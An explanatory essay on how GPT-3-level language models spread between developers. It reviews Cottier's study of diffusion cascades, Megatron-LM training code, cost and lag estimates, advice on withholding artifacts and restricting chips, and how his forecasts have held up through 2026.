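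This worked well up to about 20 billion weights. Beyond that, a model no longer fits in one server, and the chips have to exchange results over slower connections. OpenAI had solved this problem for GPT-3 but did not publish its software or explain its solution. Narayanan, Shoeybi and colleagues worked out a solution in *Efficient Large-Scale Language Model Training on GPU Clusters Using Megatron-LM* (2021) and added it to the open code.

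They kept tensor parallelism within each server and put different layers on different servers, so that data passes from one to the next as on an assembly line. They then ran several copies of this arrangement on different portions of the data. The drawback of an assembly line is that the later stages wait at the start of each batch and the earlier ones wait at the end. With p stages and a batch cut into m pieces, the time lost is

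idle time / useful computing time = (p − 1) / m

With four stages and eight pieces, the loss is 3/8, or 37.5%. Narayanan and colleagues reduced this by giving each chip several separate groups of layers. Using two groups per chip halves the loss to about 19%, but the chips must communicate more. On 3,072 A100s, their system trained a model with a trillion weights at 52% of the chips' peak speed. A poor combination of the same methods could halve the speed, so the paper's advice on choosing a combination was useful in itself.

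Meta used Megatron-LM code for OPT-175B, AI21 Labs used it for Jurassic-1-Jumbo, and BigScience used it for BLOOM. EleutherAI also used it. Meta reported reaching 47% of peak speed, close to Nvidia's result, so the open code may have helped Meta both to build OPT-175B and to lower its cost.

The 2021 paper probably mattered less for Jurassic-1-Jumbo. It came out in April, and Cottier estimates that AI21 Labs finished training the model in June. The company must have planned most of the project before April, although it could have used earlier versions of the code.

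A former Brown University student who had copied GPT-2 told Shevlane that, with Megatron's code and enough money, a high-school student could do the same. Cottier's similar claim about GPT-3 and the improved code goes too far. Meta had the code and still needed 11 people and 78 days, and Leahy thought adapting DeepSpeed for EleutherAI took "five to 10 good engineers".

### How much time and money publication saved

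In his post on publication decisions, Cottier estimated the effects of releasing particular artifacts. None of these figures is a measurement.

| Artifact | Who benefits | Estimated saving (90% CI) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3's hyperparameters, published | anyone copying GPT-3 | 8% of total compute (1 to 20%) |
| GPT-3's training code, had OpenAI published it | EleutherAI | two months (one to six) |
| GPT-3's training code, had OpenAI published it | Meta | two weeks (one to six) |
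| A large dataset and the code to prepare it, had they been available | EleutherAI | four weeks (one to ten) |

Hyperparameters are settings that a developer chooses before training, such as how far to adjust the weights at each step, and finding good ones takes trial runs. Cottier guessed that these runs used 35% of a project's compute, while a researcher at an industry lab suggested about 10%. He gave the researcher's figure three times as much weight as his own and got 16%. He then halved that, because a team without GPT-3's settings could have started from those of similar models. By this estimate, knowing the settings would save a team copying GPT-3 about $440,000.

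EleutherAI used GPT-3's settings as a guide because it lacked the resources to search for its own. Cottier's post estimates that this shortened the project by two weeks (90% CI: zero to six weeks), but Rethink Priorities' summary gives one month (zero to three months). He doesn't explain the difference, though each range includes the other estimate.

Cottier attributes the larger effect of training code on EleutherAI to its smaller and less experienced team. The difference in project length also explains much of it, because the training code would have saved each project roughly 15 to 20% of its total time. EleutherAI's volunteers worked on their code for about 14 months, mostly part-time, while Meta's project took 11 weeks.

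These figures cover only GPT-3's own code, which nobody outside OpenAI had. Cottier gives no estimate of how much time developers saved by using Megatron-LM, the artifact he considers most important. He bases its score of 5 on how many developers used it, which is good evidence that it was useful but little indication of how much later their models would have appeared without it.

### Testing the idea

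Cottier's definition of a diffusion cascade includes any relevant artifact that speeds up diffusion, even if it has no connection to the others. The word "cascade" suggests something stronger, in which one release leads to the next. Megatron fits that stronger sense. GPT-2 inspired Nvidia's model, whose code became the basis for the 2021 work, which others then used to train much larger models. The Pile's path from EleutherAI to Meta is a shorter example. But the four drivers could also have helped independently, and Cottier does not try to separate their independent effects from the effect of one release leading to another.

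EleutherAI used both training tools, GPT-3's published settings, its own smaller models and its own dataset, but still did not produce a GPT-3-like model. DeepMind trained Gopher on its own software before the 2021 Megatron paper came out. A cascade was therefore not enough for a group short of chips, and a leading lab could do without one. It probably helped most for developers such as AI21 Labs and BigScience, which could obtain the compute but had less experience of training at that scale.

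Cottier largely agrees about the leading labs. He was 90% confident that training code published a year or more after a model would speed up these labs' later releases by no more than a month, because they already had private code for the same purpose. He makes an exception for code that contains an improvement new to them.

Later evidence suggests that open tools can help large developers too, though mainly as a starting point. *MegaScale* (2024) describes a system that the Chinese company ByteDance built to train models on more than 10,000 chips. On a model of GPT-3's size, it ran up to 1.34 times as fast as Megatron-LM, enough to finish the same training in about three-quarters of the time. ByteDance's engineers measured their improvements by adding them to the original Megatron-LM one after another. A newcomer with the open code could come fairly close to a large company's speed, while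 the company kept an advantage by improving the code privately.

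## Limiting the spread of frontier models: the advice and its record

Cottier argues that GPT-3-like models stayed scarce for two years because training one was very expensive and no developer published the weights. In Rethink Priorities' summary, he generalises that limiting diffusion is much easier while both conditions hold. If training becomes cheap but developers keep their weights closed, he expects security and secrecy about methods to matter more and diffusion to be harder to limit overall.

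Limiting the spread of a model's capabilities by keeping weights closed is difficult, because every developer with a comparable model has to do it. OpenAI kept GPT-3 closed, but by August 2022 researchers could apply to Tsinghua University for a model that was probably as good.

Anyone who has the weights can also use them cheaply. Cottier estimated that using BLOOM for a year to produce 1% of Twitter's volume of text would cost $160,000 in compute (90% CI: $88,000 to $260,000) and $250,000 in labour. He concluded that limiting the development of models would work better than limiting their use. In February 2023 he added a note that he had changed his view of how the costs of development and use compare.

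### Two cheaper models

When a reader asked why GPT-2 had seemed to spread faster than GPT-3, Cottier replied that GPT-3 took about 100 times as much compute to train, and that OpenAI had released smaller versions of GPT-2 but not of GPT-3. AI21 Labs trained a model like GPT-2 and, according to Shevlane, followed OpenAI's release schedule out of respect for its colleagues there, although it did not think the risks justified the delay. Once other developers could afford to train such a model, limiting its spread depended partly on their willingness to delay release too.

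Stable Diffusion, a 2022 image generator, competed with OpenAI's DALL-E 2. The Decoder reported in *Training cost for Stable Diffusion was just $600,000* that anyone could download the model for free and run it on a graphics card with about 5 gigabytes of memory. The downloaded version had none of the web version's restrictions on prompts.

Cottier estimated that Stable Diffusion was about 36 times cheaper to train than GPT-3. It took about a sixth of the compute, and its developers used chips that he thought were up to six times as cost-effective. His $12 million estimate for GPT-3, however, is only 20 times the $600,000 reported for Stable Diffusion. Either figure supports his argument that cheap models spread faster. Stable Diffusion was also small enough that its developers did not have to split it across many chips, as GPT-3's developers did.

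In both cases, training was cheap and developers published weights, so neither shows how much each condition matters. OpenAI's o1 is a better test of what closed weights do alone. DeepSeek started from a strong model of its own and matched o1 in four months without access to its weights.

### Falling costs and the leaders' advantage

Training gets cheaper over time even if nobody publishes anything. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2025) distinguishes two effects of this. The access effect is that more developers can afford a given level of performance. The performance effect is that every developer, including those that spend the most, gets more performance for the same money.

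They cite estimates that the computing power a dollar buys doubles about every two years, and that better algorithms halve the compute needed for image recognition every nine months. If language models improve at the same rate, the cost of a given level of performance halves every

1 / (1/24 + 1/9) ≈ 6.5 months.

The cost then falls to a tenth in about 22 months. This fits the paper's example of GPT-3, which cost at least $4.6 million to train in 2020. Two years later, the company Mosaic reported that it could match GPT-3 for a tenth of the price.

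The same rate gives a rough estimate of how far a smaller developer trails a larger one:

lag ≈ 6.5 months × log2(leader's spending / follower's spending)

A developer with a tenth of the leader's budget is about 22 months behind, and one with a hundredth is about 43 months behind. These gaps do not shrink as training gets cheaper, because the leader benefits too.

The estimate assumes that budgets stay constant, everyone has the same methods and nobody shares models. Pilz and colleagues point out that the largest spenders have raised their budgets faster than others and may keep some of their improvements private, which would widen the gap. If extra performance stops being useful for some task, followers can catch up. Publishing a model's weights immediately removes the gap for that model.

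In *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities*, Heim and Pilz call the lag a critical period in which governments and leading developers can build defences before a dangerous capability spreads. However, some dangerous capabilities may never need much compute. Pilz and colleagues note that AlphaFold, DeepMind's model for predicting the shapes of proteins, took about a thousandth of GPT-3's training compute, and that similar tools could help someone develop biological weapons.

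### What Cottier advised

Cottier wanted to delay transformative AI, keep the number of leading developers small and favour the more responsible ones. He thought limiting access to compute deserved the most attention, because he expected compute to remain crucial to progress and considered it easier to govern than data or ideas. He left the details to other researchers.

*Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) explains why compute is a convenient target for regulation. When progress comes mainly from larger training runs, regulators can see who is buying the chips and energy, and can roughly predict what the models will be able to do. Both become harder if developers find other ways to improve their models.

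Because of diffusion cascades, Cottier also advised developers to consider withholding specialised training software, large new datasets and details of how they split training across chips, in addition to protecting their weights. For datasets, he proposed structured access, in which the owner lets others train models on the data without handing it over. As far as he knew, nobody had proposed this before.

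Cottier ranks algorithmic insights first among the things developers should be careful about publishing, followed by training data, models, software tools and training code. This order is not entirely consistent with his scores for what sped up diffusion in the past, in which software tools came first, well above datasets. This may be because tools mostly helped smaller developers, while he was more concerned about leading developers, who had their own.

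He also suggested that leading developers discuss the risks of disclosure in private, and thought researchers at Google were the most important people to approach. He guessed that well-prepared discussions had a 20% chance (90% CI: 1 to 50%) of leading the top developers to publish one fewer major insight (something like the Chinchilla scaling law) a year. He recommended more spending on security too, but had not studied its costs and benefits in detail. Where research or commercial uses justified access to the most capable models, he favoured structured access. He thought his proposals for data and insights were probably worth carrying out, but wanted more research on them first.

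Cottier's case studies offer much evidence on only one of these measures, delaying publication. He guessed that OpenAI published GPT-3 seven months after training it and could have done so four months sooner. DeepMind waited twelve months with Gopher and, by his estimate, could have published nine months sooner. The four-month and nine-month figures assume that a paper takes about three months to prepare.

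Irving told Cottier that DeepMind withheld Gopher's weights and code to reduce the spread of potentially harmful artifacts, and Cottier suspected that the delay in publishing it had the same purpose. He thought both delays had probably slowed diffusion significantly, but did not estimate by how much. Gopher is weak evidence for this, because by the time DeepMind announced it in December 2021, other developers had probably finished training seven GPT-3-like models, from HyperClova to PaLM. They evidently did not need Gopher to be published first, though earlier publication might have helped them finish sooner or build better models.

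### The case for openness

Cottier thought diffusion could be good, because outsiders with access to capable models can scrutinise the leading developers and do their own safety research. He expected OPT-175B and BLOOM to at least double the amount of research that depended on such access, while speeding up progress on practical tasks by only about two weeks (90% CI: zero to two months). If both guesses are right, releasing models two years behind the leaders was, on balance, good for safety.

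Openness also spreads economic power. Bruegel (2025), a Brussels think tank, sees cheaper language models as a chance for European companies to catch up in smaller models and applications. But using a model with published weights also takes computing infrastructure and technical skill, so *Beyond Release* (2025) distinguishes making a model available from making it usable. BLOOM, for example, was free to download, but few individuals had the hardware to run it.

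Keeping a model closed can also lead others to release similar models openly. Meta complained in its paper on OPT-175B that restricted access had made it harder for researchers to understand large language models. BigScience presented BLOOM as a way to extend full access beyond a few companies. If a wealthy rival responds to a closed model by publishing an equivalent, the original developer has gained only the time the rival needs to produce it.

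Cottier expected this pattern to last at least five years, until about December 2027. He was 70% confident that at least one developer would be able to match the best language models within a year and would want to spread them. Assuming this, he was 80% confident that frustration among poorer developers would persuade a richer one to help. Together, these estimates give a 56% probability that both would happen.

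### The forecasts so far

| Forecast | Confidence | Record by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The top three developers publish less on average | 70% | probably right |
| A developer willing to share stays within a year of the best models | 70% | right so far |
| Poorer developers stay more than two years behind | part of the 80% forecast | hard to test |
| Models become more tempting to steal | none given | plausible |
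| Models at GPT-3's level spread faster | none given | right |

OpenAI, at least, has become more secretive about its methods. It published GPT-3's main training settings but kept most of o1's method secret.

European law requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data, and Tech Policy Press' *how big ai developers are skirting a mandate for training data transparency* covers their efforts to avoid doing so. Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* argues that such summaries would reveal no real competitive secrets, because all the major developers use more or less the same public data. If that is right, hiding the sources does little to limit diffusion and makes outside scrutiny harder. Cottier's advice to withhold datasets is easier to defend, since a cleaned dataset saves a rival work that a list of sources does not.

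The forecast about sharing has proved fairly accurate. Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models, those whose weights anyone can download, have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months on its combined index of capabilities. That is about the gap between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI had earlier measured a gap of three months, and *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that the gap has widened slightly since October 2025.

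Other measures show longer lags:

- In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page put the lag in cyber capabilities at six to seven months. The best open model was GLM-5.3, from Z.ai, the company that helped Tsinghua University build GLM-130B.
- Britain's AI safety institute found a lag of four to seven months in cyber capabilities, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026).
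- A comparison of 17 benchmarks, *how far behind are open models*, found a lag of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten months on private ones.

The difference between public and private tests suggests that general indexes may overstate the abilities of open models, perhaps because developers can prepare for tests they can see. These comparisons also cannot include models that the leading companies keep to themselves. But even the longest of these lags is shorter than the twelve months Cottier allowed.

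Cottier's prediction that poorer developers would stay more than two years behind is harder to check, because he did not say which developers he meant. By the formula above, a developer with about a thirteenth of the leader's budget would be two years behind, so the prediction is plausible for universities and volunteer groups.

The formula fits Chinese companies less well. Cottier, now a senior researcher at Epoch AI, estimated in November 2026 that Huawei's data center in Horinger has 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest AI data center. If the two countries' training budgets had the same ratio, the formula would give a lag of about 25 months. Z.ai's lag in cyber capabilities is about a quarter of that. Two data centers are a poor basis for comparing two countries, but the size of the difference between the two lags suggests that Chinese developers have benefited from something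 the formula leaves out, such as open publication or other companies' models.

Cottier predicted only that the incentive to steal models would grow. When he asked two security specialists at Anthropic in 2022, neither could recall a case of model theft, though one warned that a fully successful theft would go unnoticed. In February 2023, soon after his study, Meta offered its LLaMA models to approved researchers, and someone soon put the weights online. According to *Open-Source LLMs* on Schneier on Security, researchers and programmers immediately began to modify the model, and people could soon run such models on a laptop. The leak exposed a weakness in this arrangement, which Meta had also used for OPT-175B, because once many people hold copies of the weights, any one of them can publish the model.

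LLaMA also helped confirm that models at GPT-3's level would spread faster. In 2022, running GPT-3 itself would have taken several of the best AI chips.

### Distillation

Cottier's four routes of diffusion do not include distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one. He looked for attempts at a related method, stealing models by querying them, and found none involving GPT-3-like models. According to Bruegel, developers collect chains of thought from a large "teacher" model and use them to train a small "student". This additional training is relatively cheap and saves the student's developer much of the cost of teaching it the same skills from scratch.

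Distillation is a problem for structured access because it needs only a model's outputs, which an online interface provides even though it protects the weights. Hiding the chain of thought, as OpenAI did with o1, withholds some of the most useful training material but leaves the answers available. Closed weights therefore offer less protection than they did in 2022, unless the developer also limits who can use the model and how much output they can collect.

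The short lag of open models behind the frontier does not show how much distillation has contributed, because their developers can also learn from published research and from each other's releases. A better test would be whether the lag grows when the leading companies restrict access to their models' outputs.

### Restricting chips

The United States has followed Cottier's main recommendation, to focus on compute, at least with respect to China. It has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022.

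It is hard to tell how much these controls have slowed Chinese developers. Huawei's data center in Horinger uses the company's own Ascend chips, and its small capacity is consistent with a chip shortage. But a developer with fewer chips has more reason to rely on distillation, so restricting chips without restricting access to model outputs may achieve less than the gap in computing capacity suggests.
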